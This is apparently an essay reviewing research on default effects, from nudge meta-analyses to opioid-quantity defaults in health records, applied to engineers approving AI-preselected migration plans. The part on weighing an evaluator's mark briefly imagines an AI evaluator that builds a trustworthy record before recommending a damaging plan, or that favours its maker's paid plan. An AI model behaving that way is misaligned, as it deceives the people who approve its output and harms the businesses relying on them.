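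Jachimowicz and colleagues estimate that differences of this kind, rather than chance in who took part, account for about 98% of the variation between results. They found that defaults had more influence on consumer purchases and less on environmental choices. Defaults also had more influence when the design made them look like advice or like the existing state of affairs. How easy it was to keep the default made no detectable difference, although few of the experiments varied ease much.

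These comparisons are only suggestive, because two raters had to judge from descriptions of each study how its default probably worked. All the features together still left most of the variation unexplained. A designer therefore can't expect a preselected migration plan to gain the average 27 points. The actual gain could be several times smaller or considerably larger.

A second meta-analysis, *The Nudge Effect of Default Option Settings* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021), added Chinese-language databases and studies published up to the end of 2020. Across 92 studies and 112,212 people, it found an average effect of d = 0.59 (interval 0.47 to 0.71). Defaults worked better in Western countries than in Eastern ones, and better for decisions about money than for those about health or the environment. The two meta-analyses found similar averages, but they share many studies, so the second is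 only a partial check on the first.

### The dispute over publication bias

The average effect in published studies is too high if researchers and journals tend to leave failed experiments unpublished. In 2022 this problem became the subject of a public dispute about nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented that leave every option open. Nudges include defaults, reminders and clearer labels.

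*The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Interventions that changed how options were arranged, including defaults, worked better than those that only provided information or reminders. The paper found moderate publication bias but concluded that nudges work. A reply, *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022), reanalyzed the same data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias. The corrected estimate was d = 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14.

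This is a serious challenge to nudging in general, but it doesn't show that defaults have no effect. The estimate is an average over very different interventions, so defaults could have a strong effect even if many of the others have little or none. Maier and colleagues noted that results varied enough for some nudges to be effective.

The two meta-analyses of defaults also tested for publication bias, using a method called trim-and-fill, and both concluded that their averages were, if anything, too low. Results from small studies vary widely, but without bias they should scatter about evenly on both sides of the average. If one side looks sparse, the method estimates which studies are missing and adds them. Jachimowicz and colleagues added eight studies, which raised their average from 0.68 to 0.80. Zhao and colleagues added 16, which raised theirs from 0.59 to 0.74.

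It would be odd for researchers to hide their most successful experiments, but Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that nobody bothers to report another replication of an effect that everyone believes is strong. The scatter can also be uneven because defaults work better in some settings than in others, and in that case trim-and-fill adds studies that were never missing. Because results vary so much between studies, trim-and-fill is weak evidence that the averages are too low, and it can't rule out that they are too high.

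Better evidence comes from studies that would probably have been published whatever they found. Xiao and colleagues committed to a plan before collecting data, and they reported the question that failed to replicate along with the three that replicated. The retirement research used company records covering every eligible employee, and automatic enrollment raised participation at one firm after another. Defaults can therefore have real and sometimes large effects, but the published average is a poor guide to their typical size.

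### How long people take to decide

White and colleagues suspected that some of the variation depends on how much time people have to decide. A passenger choosing a taxi tip has a few seconds, while parents can think about a vaccine for weeks. In four experiments, the researchers gave people a 10-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to charity. The default was to donate for some people and to keep the money for others.

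In the first experiment, 122 people could take as long as they liked to decide. The donation default increased giving among those who decided in less than 1.6 seconds and reduced it among those who took more than 3.9 seconds. People who had already decided to accept the default may have clicked sooner, so the researchers then controlled the time. They gave some participants two seconds to choose and others no limit, though those without a limit typically took only about six seconds.

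White and colleagues pooled these experiments with several others they had run. Among people with two seconds to decide, 78% donated if donating was the default and 33% if it wasn't, so the default made a difference of 45 percentage points. Among people with no time limit, the figures were 61% and 51%, a difference of 10 points. In the fourth experiment, which the researchers preregistered and ran with 637 people, the difference without a time limit was only 2 points and not statistically significant.

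The 45-point figure probably overstates how much time pressure changes people's thinking. In the third experiment, people under the limit took two seconds on average, so many evidently used all the time they had. The page then moved on by itself, and some of those who "chose" the default may just have failed to click on the alternative in time. The two-second condition looks more like the timers in coding agents that answer their own questions when time runs out than like a hurried decision. In the fourth experiment, the default had a smaller effect on people who knew about the limit than on those who didn't (46 points against 65), so if a plan generator uses a timer at all, it should at least show it to people.

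More time doesn't reliably remove the influence of a default. In Xiao and colleagues' replication, people typically spent 20 to 30 seconds on the options after reading the scenario, and most scenarios still showed a clear bias. White and colleagues cite an earlier light bulb experiment in which the default had the same influence on people who took about 20 seconds as on those who took about a minute. New employees can have months to think about their retirement plan and may spend none of that time on it. An engineer with all afternoon to review three plans could also leave them unreviewed.

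The low stakes also limit the result. Ten cents is too little for most people to care about, and nobody had to read anything long to choose. The experiments make it plausible that defaults matter less when people have time to act on a preference they already have, but they don't show what happens when forming that preference takes half an hour of reading.

### From yes-or-no defaults to several detailed plans

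Much of the effect of the classic defaults came from people who did nothing. An employee who never opens the letter about retirement savings is enrolled in the plan, and a Belgian who never thinks about organ donation is presumed to consent. An engineer choosing between an AI's plans for a database has to click before anything happens, unless the system has a timer. Because she is at least present for the decision, part of the effect found for retirement savings and organ donation would disappear.

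The published averages also compare two opposite defaults, while a designer deciding whether to preselect plan A is choosing between a default and no default. If the two defaults moved choices equally far in opposite directions, preselecting plan A would increase its share by about 13 points, half the average difference of 27. Where most engineers already prefer plan A, the increase could be as small as the 3 points in the organ donation experiment.

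Other evidence suggests that defaults could be stronger among detailed plans. Comparing them takes effort, and an engineer who finds them hard to tell apart has less reason to switch from the one already selected. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's best evidence on this point comes from Harvard, whose employees could choose among eight health plans in 1986. Blue Cross/Blue Shield was the dominant plan in 1980, before several of the others existed. Among employees aged 52 to 61, 25% of new enrollees chose it, compared with 50% of those who had enrolled before 1980. In the youngest group, the figures were 6% and 27%. Only 3% or 4% of employees changed plans in most years.

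Long-standing employees may have had good reasons to stay, such as keeping a doctor they trusted. When Blue Cross/Blue Shield introduced a cheaper version that still let people choose their own doctor, 5% of all enrollees moved to it within a year. So people did respond to what a plan contained, at least when the new plan was easy to compare with the old one. If plan A has to be the default in the migration, this is a reason to describe plans B and C by how they differ from it.

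A default can also influence an engineer who changes the plan. In another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, students acted as a water commissioner dividing a reservoir between a town and its farmers during a drought. They could choose almost any amount, but they knew what the previous commissioner had given the town. When that amount was 200,000 acre-feet higher, the students gave the town about 50,000 acre-feet more, or about a quarter of the difference. An engineer who edits plan A may likewise end up closer to plan A than if she had started from plan B, even though her edit is logged as a rejection of the default.

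None of these studies tested a preselected plan among several written by an AI. The status quo equations are the closest guide, and for three equally attractive plans they imply a gain of about 12 points for the preselected one. An effect of that size would matter to a company that approves thousands of plans, but most engineers would still be choosing by what the plans contain. The default would decide nearly every outcome only if another factor contributed, such as a timer that ran out before engineers finished reading, or engineers never opening plans B and C.

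## Why people follow a mark

Suppose preselecting plan A raises the share of engineers who choose it by 12 percentage points. Whether that is a problem depends on why the additional engineers chose it. If they took the preselection as advice from an evaluator that has more information than they do, removing it would leave them worse informed. If they kept plan A because it was already selected and they had other work to do, removing the preselection might lead them to use their own judgment.

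*Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) considers three explanations for why people keep a default. They may read it as a recommendation, which is called implied endorsement. They may treat it as something they already have and use it as the reference point for judging the other options. Or they may keep it because choosing another option takes effort.

Each explanation suggests a different response from the designer. If people take the default as advice, the designer can recommend it openly or tell them it isn't a recommendation. If people keep the default to avoid effort, the designer can make choosing easier and preselect what they would have picked anyway. If people form their preferences around the preselected option, the designer has to predict which option will serve them best.

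Decision Science News argues that a default restricts autonomy if people follow it because they don't know they have a choice or because switching costs too much. It suggests finding out what most people choose without a default or time pressure, then making that the default. This method is less useful for migrations, where the best plan for most shops may be wrong for a shop with a promotion that evening.

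### The mark as advice

McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) tested implied endorsement with questions about organ donation and retirement savings. They found that people's own attitudes influence which default they would set for others, and that people given a default see it as the recommended course of action. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* is a preregistered replication and extension of this work with 602 Americans.

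This research used imagined situations, and an engineer can recognize a recommendation without following it. But the research explains why an engineer may interpret the preselection of plan A as a recommendation, even if the AI doesn't praise the plan. A "recommended" label leaves less to infer, so the engineer mainly has to decide how much weight to give it.

### How much weight a mark deserves

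Suppose the engineer at first considers plans A, B and C equally likely to be best. The evaluator marks the best plan 80% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to mark either of the other two. It marks A. She then reads the plans herself and finds evidence that is three times as likely if B is best as it is if either A or C is best. Her evidence is independent of the evaluator's.

Bayes' rule combines the two opinions. For each plan, she multiplies its initial probability by the chance that the evaluator would mark A if that plan were best, and then by the relative strength of her own evidence:

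A: 1/3 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.267

B: 1/3 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.100

C: 1/3 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.033

Dividing each result by their total gives probabilities of about 67% for A, 25% for B and 8% for C. She should therefore take plan A, although her own reading favored B. The mark favors A over B by 8 to 1, so she should choose B only if her own evidence favors it by more than 8 to 1.

If her evidence is always about this strong, she will be right 60% of the time without the mark and 80% of the time if she follows it. Removing the mark would make her choices more independent but less accurate. A large mark effect therefore doesn't prove carelessness, because a rational engineer in this position would choose whichever plan the evaluator marked. Reading the plans is still worthwhile if it could turn up evidence stronger than 8 to 1, such as a missing backup step in plan A.

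But the engineer rarely knows that the evaluator is right 80% of the time. With three plans and evenly split errors, a mark from an evaluator with accuracy *a* multiplies the odds of the marked plan against each of the others by 2*a* / (1 − *a*). At 60% accuracy, it multiplies them by only 3, which her evidence for B exactly cancels. If she thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be right 80% of the time or to be guessing, its average accuracy is about 57%, and she should choose B.

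Deliberate errors reduce the value of a mark even when the average accuracy stays the same. Suppose the evaluator's maker earns more from plan A. The evaluator marks A whenever A is best, but also in 30% of the cases where B or C is best. It is still right 80% of the time, but a mark on A now favors it by only 1 to 0.3, or about 3.3 to 1. A mark on B would be completely reliable, because this evaluator marks B only when B is best.

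If the evaluator marks A but the engineer's own evidence favors B by 3 to 1, her conclusion depends on what she believes about the evaluator, as the table shows.

| Belief about the evaluator | A is best | B is best | C is best | Evidence at which B draws level with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, errors split evenly | 67% | 25% | 8% | 8 to 1 |
| Equally likely to be right 80% of the time or guessing | 40% | 45% | 15% | 2.6 to 1 |
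| Right 80% of the time, every error favors A | 45% | 41% | 14% | 3.3 to 1 |
| Always marks A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1 to 1 |

These calculations treat all mistakes as equally bad. An attacker who controlled the evaluator could build up a good record on migrations that didn't matter before marking a damaging plan as recommended. The engineer's figure for the evaluator's past performance would be accurate, but it wouldn't protect her from that plan.

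### Do people discount a mark they distrust?

*Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2013) tested this with a card game played by 288 people, mostly students. In each of 50 rounds, a player guessed whether nine cards were mostly red or mostly black after seeing two or five of them. Another player, the default-setter, had a hint that was right 80% of the time and chose which answer to preselect. The first player could accept that answer or opt out and choose one.

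Opting out took the same effort for everyone, but the default-setters had different interests. In one group, they earned money when the other player answered correctly. In another, they earned money only when the other player answered "red", whatever the cards were. The third group had equal numbers of both kinds of default-setter, and players couldn't tell which kind they had.

Players accepted 90% of defaults from setters who shared their interests, 74% in the mixed group and 58% from setters who were paid for "red". Someone who ignored the default completely would still have agreed with it about half the time, so players gave little weight to defaults from setters paid for "red". Their suspicion was justified, because those setters preselected the answer their hint supported only 56% of the time, compared with 98% for setters who shared the players' interests. Because effort was the same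 in every group, the differences in acceptance are good evidence that people treat a default as information and consider its source.

How much the players knew also mattered. Players whose own cards made them at least 94% sure almost always rejected a default that contradicted their cards. Those who were 69% or 77% sure still accepted about a fifth of the contradictory defaults from self-interested setters, although Altmann and colleagues had predicted that they would accept almost none. Those who were 77% sure would have earned more by relying on their own cards. These players knew exactly how the setters earned money and saw the right answer after every round. An engineer usually knows less about the evaluator's incentives and never finds out how plans B and C would have gone, so she may discount a biased mark even less.

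Distrust can also make a default counterproductive. *The Skeptical Shopper* (Brown and Krishna, 2004) reports two experiments in which the size and even the direction of the default effect depended on whether shoppers thought about how sellers behave. If plan A used a paid service from the agent's maker, preselecting it might therefore drive some engineers to plan B, even if A was best. Naming an independent evaluator beside the mark could prevent this.

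A later paper, *Communicating Through Defaults* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2025), tested whether a default is just another way of giving advice. In the experiment, preregistered as *Defaults vs. Direct Advice* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2018), the first player either set a default or sent the second player a message. People were more likely to follow a default than to accept equally informative advice.

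Information alone can't explain that difference, so one or both of the other explanations probably account for the extra influence of a default. The difference is a reason to prefer a recommended label to preselection, since a label can give the engineer the same information with less pressure to accept the recommended plan.

### The preselected option as a reference point

Dinner and colleagues asked people to imagine that a contractor had just fitted 18 light bulbs in their home. Some were told the bulbs were cheap, inefficient incandescent ones, and others that they were expensive, efficient fluorescent ones. The contractor offered to swap them without charging for labor. In the first experiment, with 190 people, 44% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed, compared with 20% when fluorescent bulbs were. A second experiment gave almost the same result.

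The researchers explain this with query theory, which holds that people decide by thinking of reasons for one option and then the other. The reasons that come to mind first make later ones harder to recall, so the first option considered has an advantage. A default makes people begin with the reasons for keeping it. When participants listed their thoughts, they tended to give more reasons for keeping the installed bulbs, and to give them earlier. Their lists also predicted which bulbs they chose.

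Participants who said they had chosen what the contractor seemed to want were no more likely than other participants to keep the installed bulbs. This is only weak evidence against implied endorsement, because people may not notice that a hint has influenced them.

A third experiment, with 126 people, changed the order of the reasons directly. Some participants had to list their reasons for the installed bulbs first, and others had to start with their reasons for the alternative. The two defaults produced choices that differed by 39 percentage points in the first group, but in the second the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant.

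Dinner and colleagues conclude that reversing the order of the reasons eliminates the default effect, but the default and the order might have influenced choices separately. If the default moved choices by 23 points, as in the second experiment, and the order moved them by 16, the difference would be 39 points when they worked together and 7 when they worked against each other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that thinking about the alternatives first can offset a default, but weaker evidence that defaults work by changing which reasons come to mind.

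The engineer doesn't own plan A the way the participants were asked to imagine owning their new bulbs. A label probably gives her little sense of possession, and a highlighted button only slightly more. The order of her thoughts is easier to influence. If the screen shows plan A in full and collapses B and C, she will start with the reasons for A. Before she confirms, the system could ask her for one advantage of B or C and one drawback of A. That would push her toward the alternatives, so to stay neutral, a designer would have to vary which plan came first.

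### Keeping the mark to save effort

To isolate the effect of effort, *Defaults with Misaligned Incentives* (Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues, 2021) varied how much people gained by deciding quickly. The 202 students made 12 insurance decisions. In each round, a computer would draw one of 100 colored squares, and four of the five colors meant a loss unless the student had insured against that color. Students could see only ten squares, so they had to estimate the risks. Some started each round with no insurance and others with all four losing colors insured, and both groups could change the selection with a few clicks.

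Students who worked at their own pace took about 16 seconds a decision. They insured an average of 2.07 colors when the default was no insurance and 2.57 when it was full insurance. Other students had to stay on each screen for 45 seconds, so thinking longer didn't make them finish later. They insured an average of 2.33 colors when the default was no insurance and 2.26 when it was full insurance, and the difference was no longer significant.

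The wait didn't change which option was preselected or what students could infer from it, so implied endorsement and a reference point can't easily explain why the default effect disappeared. The students had apparently kept the default partly because thinking took time. But few of them stopped thinking altogether. Among those who could work at their own pace and had full insurance as the default, only a quarter kept all four colors insured in at least half of the rounds.

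This experiment is better evidence on effort than Jachimowicz and colleagues' meta-analysis because it directly varied the burden of thinking, but it covers only one kind of decision. A forced wait might also do less for the engineer. If plan A's "approve" button stayed inactive for ten minutes, she could spend them on other work, and reading plans B and C would take as much time away from that work as before.

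When a default saves people effort, they can use it on other tasks. In *The Double Dividend of Nudges*, Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2024) gave people two tasks at once in a laboratory. Good defaults improved the decisions they applied to, and people also did better on the other task because they could give it more attention. A plan generator could therefore preselect minor settings, such as where to store a backup, so that the engineer has more time to decide whether the shop should close for a night.

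### When checking isn't worth the effort

A person may accept advice that is less accurate than her own judgment if doing better would take too much work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a simple model. The AI is right with probability *P*<sub>AI</sub>, and the person working alone would be right with probability *P*<sub>H</sub>. A correct decision earns her a reward γ, a wrong one costs her a penalty β, and working alone takes effort worth λ. She compares the expected result of accepting with that of working alone:

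*P*<sub>AI</sub>γ − (1 − *P*<sub>AI</sub>)β ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub>γ − (1 − *P*<sub>H</sub>)β − λ

This simplifies to a rule for accepting the AI's advice:

*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose the engineer gains $300 from a good choice of plan and loses $700 from a bad one, and comparing the plans herself takes $100 worth of work. The last term is 100 / (300 + 700), or 10 percentage points. If the evaluator is right 70% of the time and she would be right 78% of the time, she accepts the mark, because the comparison would take $100 of work and gain her only $80 on average. If the reward and penalty were ten times as large, the last term would fall to one point and she would do the comparison.

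Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance and trace it to incentives because it can happen even when people are rational and know both probabilities. But if the $1,000 covers everything at stake, accepting the mark is the right decision, and calling it overreliance ignores the value of the engineer's time. The problem arises when others bear most of the cost of a mistake. If a bad migration costs the shop $50,000 and the engineer only $700, she will check much less than the shop wants.

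The model also predicts that people will defer more when they care little about the result. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* gives the choice of search engine as an example where a default is likely to work for this reason, and notes that Google paid Apple and Mozilla billions of dollars to be the default.

A real approver has more options than the one in the model. She can combine the mark with her own evidence, as in the Bayesian example, or check only the steps she couldn't reverse. A short list of those steps might reduce λ enough to make checking them worthwhile, even if fully comparing three plans is not.

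Holstein and colleagues considered changing the reward instead, by adding a bonus for correct decisions that people reach on their own. In the model, a bonus of λ / *P*<sub>H</sub> exactly cancels the effect of effort. In the engineer's case, that bonus would be about $128. They tested the idea with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose one themselves from 16 categories.

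The 60 people in the baseline group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had chosen the answer themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, but could get a 6-pence bonus only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low. The maximum payment was the same for all three groups.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
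|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Average number of pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, which supports the model's prediction that incentives affect reliance. The evidence that the bonuses improved decisions is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report statistically significant differences in accuracy, but overall these are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally too small to distinguish from chance with 60 people per group. People with the targeted bonus also completed fewer pictures than the baseline group, so they probably got slightly fewer right in total.

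Some people also only appeared to work independently. They could click to solve a picture themselves and then enter the answer the AI had just given. The rate of such matching answers was 45% with a bonus on every picture, compared with 17% in the baseline group. Some of these people may have agreed with the AI, but others admitted doing it for the money. If a company paid engineers to write their own comparison of the plans, they could likewise copy the evaluator's reasons for plan A into the form.

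## Whether trained experts resist preselected options: evidence from electronic health records

Many of the people in the experiments on defaults were students or online volunteers with no special knowledge of the decision. An engineer who has run a dozen migrations has her own views on downtime and backups, so a preselected plan A might influence her less. Doctors are a good group for testing this because they train for years, their decisions matter, and many of them place orders through software that fills in some of the answers. When a hospital changes one setting, researchers can see the effect in thousands of real orders.

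A doctor who prescribes tablets in an electronic health record fills in a short form. Slovis, Riggio and colleagues (2021), in *Reduction in Hospital System Opioid Prescribing for Acute Pain*, describe a form at a Philadelphia hospital system that has fields for the dose, how often to take it, the number of days and the total number of tablets. The software can fill in some of these fields. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing* reports on New York clinics where a doctor who typed the name of a short-acting opioid got an order for 12 tablets, four a day. The doctor could change the numbers without giving a reason.

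An order set lists the usual orders for one situation on a single screen, often with some already selected. An order set for patients going home after a tonsil operation might include an opioid and two milder painkillers. A preselected order is like a step that stays in plan A unless the engineer removes it, while a prefilled number is like a setting she can edit.

### How far a prefilled number moves a prescription

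Leftover opioid tablets can lead to misuse, so several US hospitals have lowered the default number of tablets in their prescribing software. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of this change at 32 primary care clinics and four emergency departments in the Bronx. The researchers randomly assigned each site to keep its existing settings or get a default of 10 tablets, and analyzed new prescriptions for 21,331 patients. The lower default raised the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points and reduced the average prescription by about two tablets.

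Doctors were already prescribing less before the trial, so it needed a comparison group. The share of small prescriptions rose from 38% to 54% at the sites with the new default and from 28% to 36% at the other sites. The default's estimated effect was about 8 points, half of the total rise at the sites that used it.

Prescriptions under the old settings also show that doctors don't simply accept what the form contains. The earlier default was typically 30 tablets or blank, depending on the drug, yet the median prescription was for 15. The new default of 10 was therefore only a small change for many doctors.

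Patients prescribed opioids under the lower default were no more likely overall to need another prescription within 30 days. But in an exploratory analysis, repeat prescriptions rose more for the most tightly controlled opioids, such as oxycodone, than for other opioids. The same default for every drug may have been too low for some of these patients.

HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) reports on a randomized study by Montoy and colleagues at two emergency departments in California. The researchers randomly assigned four-week periods to a default of 5, 10 or 15 tablets, or to a blank field that the doctor had to fill in. They didn't tell the staff about the changes or the study. Across 4,320 prescriptions, each additional tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the prescription, or 0.08 after adjusting for other factors. Raising the default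 from 5 to 15 would add about one to two tablets. These doctors may have been somewhat less influenced than the students in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's reservoir question, whose answers moved by about a quarter of the difference, although the tasks are hard to compare.

*Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Chua, Thorne and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger effect. The study covered 237 patients aged 12 to 25 who had their tonsils removed at the University of Michigan. Earlier patients had typically used six or seven doses, so the researchers lowered the default in the pediatric surgeons' order set from 30 to 12. They told the doctors only that the order set was changing. Prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose from one in 70 to 27 in 61 (44%) among these surgeons' patients, but remained rare among patients of the general surgeons, whose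 software didn't change.

More than half of the pediatric surgeons' prescriptions still differed from the new default. The average fell from 22 doses to 16, a much smaller change than the jump in 12-dose prescriptions suggests. Chua and colleagues found no change in patients' pain control. They estimated that refills rose 23 percentage points relative to the comparison group, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance, so the study can't rule out that some patients received too few doses.

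Two emergency departments introduced a default of 10 tablets for opioid prescriptions, where the quantity had previously been blank. In Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities*, the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%. But the average number of tablets didn't change significantly, according to a review by Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023), *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*. Some doctors who would have prescribed fewer than 10 may have accepted the default, offsetting the reductions by others.

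A default also has limited influence when it is far from what doctors think a patient needs. The Philadelphia hospital system in Slovis and colleagues' study set the default to 10 tablets for every oral opioid, required doctors to enter the number of days, and gave them a button to select three days. The median prescription fell from 54 tablets to 42, still more than four times the default. The researchers had tried to exclude patients with chronic pain, but some probably remained and had good reason to receive more.

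### Whether seniority makes a difference

Removing a default can show who had been relying on it. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,468 prescriptions for a common opioid at an emergency department in Memphis. In March 2018 the hospital replaced a default of 20 tablets with a blank field. Over the next four months the average prescription fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4. The table shows the estimated change for attendings (fully qualified senior doctors), residents (doctors in specialist training), and nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

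| Role | Emergency medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Attendings | −4.9 tablets | −5.3 tablets |
| Residents | −5.1 tablets | −0.3 tablets |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −6.3 tablets | −0.2 tablets |

The attendings' greater experience did not appear to protect them from defaults. In emergency medicine they changed about as much as the residents did, and in surgery they were the only group to change significantly.

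The surgical residents and assistants may have kept prescribing about the same amount because 20 tablets suited their patients. Lord and colleagues think it more likely that the old default had shaped their habits, since the surgical attendings treated similar patients and prescribed less once it was gone. If so, removing a default or label may not restore independent judgment right away. An engineer who has accepted recommended overnight migrations for a year could keep choosing them after the label disappears. But the study had no comparison hospital, and growing concern about opioids may have reduced prescribing anyway.

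*By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern at an emergency department in Wisconsin. Half of all prescriptions were for exactly 20 tablets when that was the default, compared with 23% after the hospital removed it. Most of the change was toward smaller prescriptions, but the share above 20 tablets also rose, from 7.1% to 8.8%.

The wider spread could mean that doctors began matching the quantity to each patient's pain. Santistevan and colleagues point out that each doctor could instead have adopted a personal default for every patient. They didn't analyze doctors individually, so they couldn't tell which had happened. Likewise, if ten engineers choose a wider mix of plans once the label is gone, each may still be picking the same kind of plan every time.

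Removing a default doesn't always have an effect. Slovis and colleagues describe a study by Zwank and colleagues in which the average prescription rose from 15.3 to 15.8 tablets after the default was removed. Lord and colleagues suggest that removal made little difference in such cases partly because the old default was only 15 tablets. A default has little effect when it matches what people would do anyway.

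### Defaults that change what doctors order

The University of Pennsylvania's health system tried two defaults to increase prescriptions of generic drugs, which are cheaper equivalents of brand-name drugs. In the first version, a doctor who searched for a brand name saw only the generic equivalents and had to open another tab to find the brand. *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (Patel and colleagues, 2016) reports that this raised generic prescribing by 5.4 percentage points. The effect varied by type of drug. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review, lists increases of 10.5 points for beta blockers, 4 for statins and 2.1 for drugs that reduce stomach acid, though the last increase could be due to chance.

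The second version added a checkbox labeled "dispense as written" to the prescription screen. If the doctor left it empty, the patient got the generic. Penn Medicine reports that generic prescribing rose from 75% to 98%. Much of this increase could have happened without doctors changing their minds, because a doctor could keep prescribing as before and the software would now treat the order as a request for the generic.

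Doctors still noticed which drug they were prescribing and opted out of the default when they saw a reason to. They insisted on the brand about 2% of the time for most drugs, but 22% of the time for Synthroid, a thyroid drug whose hormone levels differ from those of its generic. An engineer could similarly accept most of an AI's settings but change the one that caused trouble in her last migration.

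Defaults can reduce differences in care that result from doctors' own choices. In *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, a 90-day default raised the share of statin prescriptions written for 90 days from 70.7% to 91.7%. Before the change, Hispanic patients were 19.9 percentage points less likely than non-Hispanic White patients to get the longer supply. That gap fell to 6.9 points, and differences by income disappeared. This suggests that the choices experts make without a default don't reflect only their expertise.

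The clearest evidence that a default caused a change comes from a hospital that preselected an order for a platelet count after platelet transfusions and later removed the preselection. Raban and colleagues report that the share of patients with such an order rose from 7% to 59.4%, then fell to 7.5% after the removal. Even after months of ordering the test, the doctors evidently did not think it worth ordering without the default.

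In *The effect of defaults in an electronic health record*, Probst, Shaffer and Chan (2013) asked clinicians to order laboratory tests for six fictitious children. One version of the order form had no tests preselected, one had all of them, and one had only those that experts recommended. Miliard reports in *EHR rethink may reduce unneeded tests* that clinicians ordered about three more tests when everything was preselected than with either of the other forms. Medical Xpress (2013) puts the extra cost at about $71 a patient.

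A form with every box ticked gives a doctor almost no advice about which tests matter, so the extra tests probably came from inattention or the effort of unticking boxes. Clinicians ordered more of the recommended tests with the form preset to expert choices than with the blank form, without a comparable increase in the total number of tests. This supports marking a plan as recommended when the evaluator is good, although the clinicians were treating imaginary patients.

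Doctors may also leave in place an order they would rarely have placed themselves. Courtright and colleagues ran a trial at 11 US hospitals in which software automatically ordered palliative care consultations for older patients with advanced illnesses, to relieve symptoms and discuss goals. Doctors could cancel the order. Without the default, 16.6% of patients had a consultation. HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain* reports that doctors canceled fewer than 10% of the automatic orders.

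Even so, only 43.9% of patients in the default group had a consultation, perhaps because the hospitals didn't have enough staff. Length of stay, the trial's main measure, was about the same as before, but more patients went on to hospice care. The low cancellation rate, like the approval rates for coding agents, doesn't show whether doctors had thought about each patient and agreed.

### Why some defaults move almost everyone

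Comparing these effects in percentage points can mislead, because a default can add at most 25 points if 75% of orders already matched it. The table therefore divides each increase by the share of orders that could still have changed, as Bundorf and colleagues did to calculate their persuasion rate. For the Bronx trial, the starting figure is an estimate, based on the comparison sites, of the share that sites with the new default would have reached without it. The other rows only compare two periods, so some of their effects are probably too high.

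| Default | Source | Share without it | Share with it | Share of possible changes that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 opioid tablets (counting prescriptions for 10 or fewer) | Bachhuber and colleagues | 46.5% | 54.1% | 14% |
| 10 opioid tablets (counting exactly 10) | Delgado and colleagues | 20.6% | 43.3% | 29% |
| 12 opioid doses instead of 30 | Chua and colleagues | 1.4% | 44.3% | 43% |
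| Platelet count after a transfusion | Raban and colleagues | 7.0% | 59.4% | 56% |
| 90-day supply of a statin | *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* | 70.7% | 91.7% | 72% |
| Continuous heart monitoring | Raban and colleagues | 21.3% | 79.1% | 73% |
| Generic drug unless the doctor ticks a box | Patel and colleagues | 75% | 98% | 92% |

Doctors have stronger views about some of these decisions than others. The number of opioid tablets affects a patient's pain and risk of addiction, and a doctor who often treats sprained ankles probably has a usual number in mind. Few doctors care whether a pharmacy supplies a brand-name drug or an equivalent generic, but when they did care, as with Synthroid, they opted out of the generic about ten times as often.

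Defaults probably also have more effect when doctors can easily overlook them. A doctor is likely to read the quantity before signing a prescription, because it is one of the main things on it. An extra test is easier to miss because it is one line among many in an order set. With the generic default, the doctor didn't even have to look at the checkbox. Effort probably explains less of the difference, because typing a new number takes hardly more work than ticking a box.

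Weak study designs also account for some of the range. Only one of the 18 studies that Raban and colleagues reviewed had a low risk of bias, and only one was a randomized trial. The randomized opioid studies found some of the smallest effects.

This suggests that expertise will protect some of an engineer's migration decisions better than others. She is likely to question a preselected plan that closes the shop for a night, because she knows what a night of sales is worth. She is less likely to question a preselected setting deep in that plan, such as how long to keep the old database before deleting it, even if a mistake there would cost more.

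### One alternative or several

Doctors who find it hard to choose among several options might fall back on whatever they were already doing. A 1995 experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir seemed to show this. Doctors read about a patient with hip arthritis who was due to see a surgeon, and could leave that plan alone or add a drug to it. When the researchers offered one drug, 47% of doctors added it, but when they offered two, only 28% added either. Designers could take this as a reason to show people just one plan to approve.

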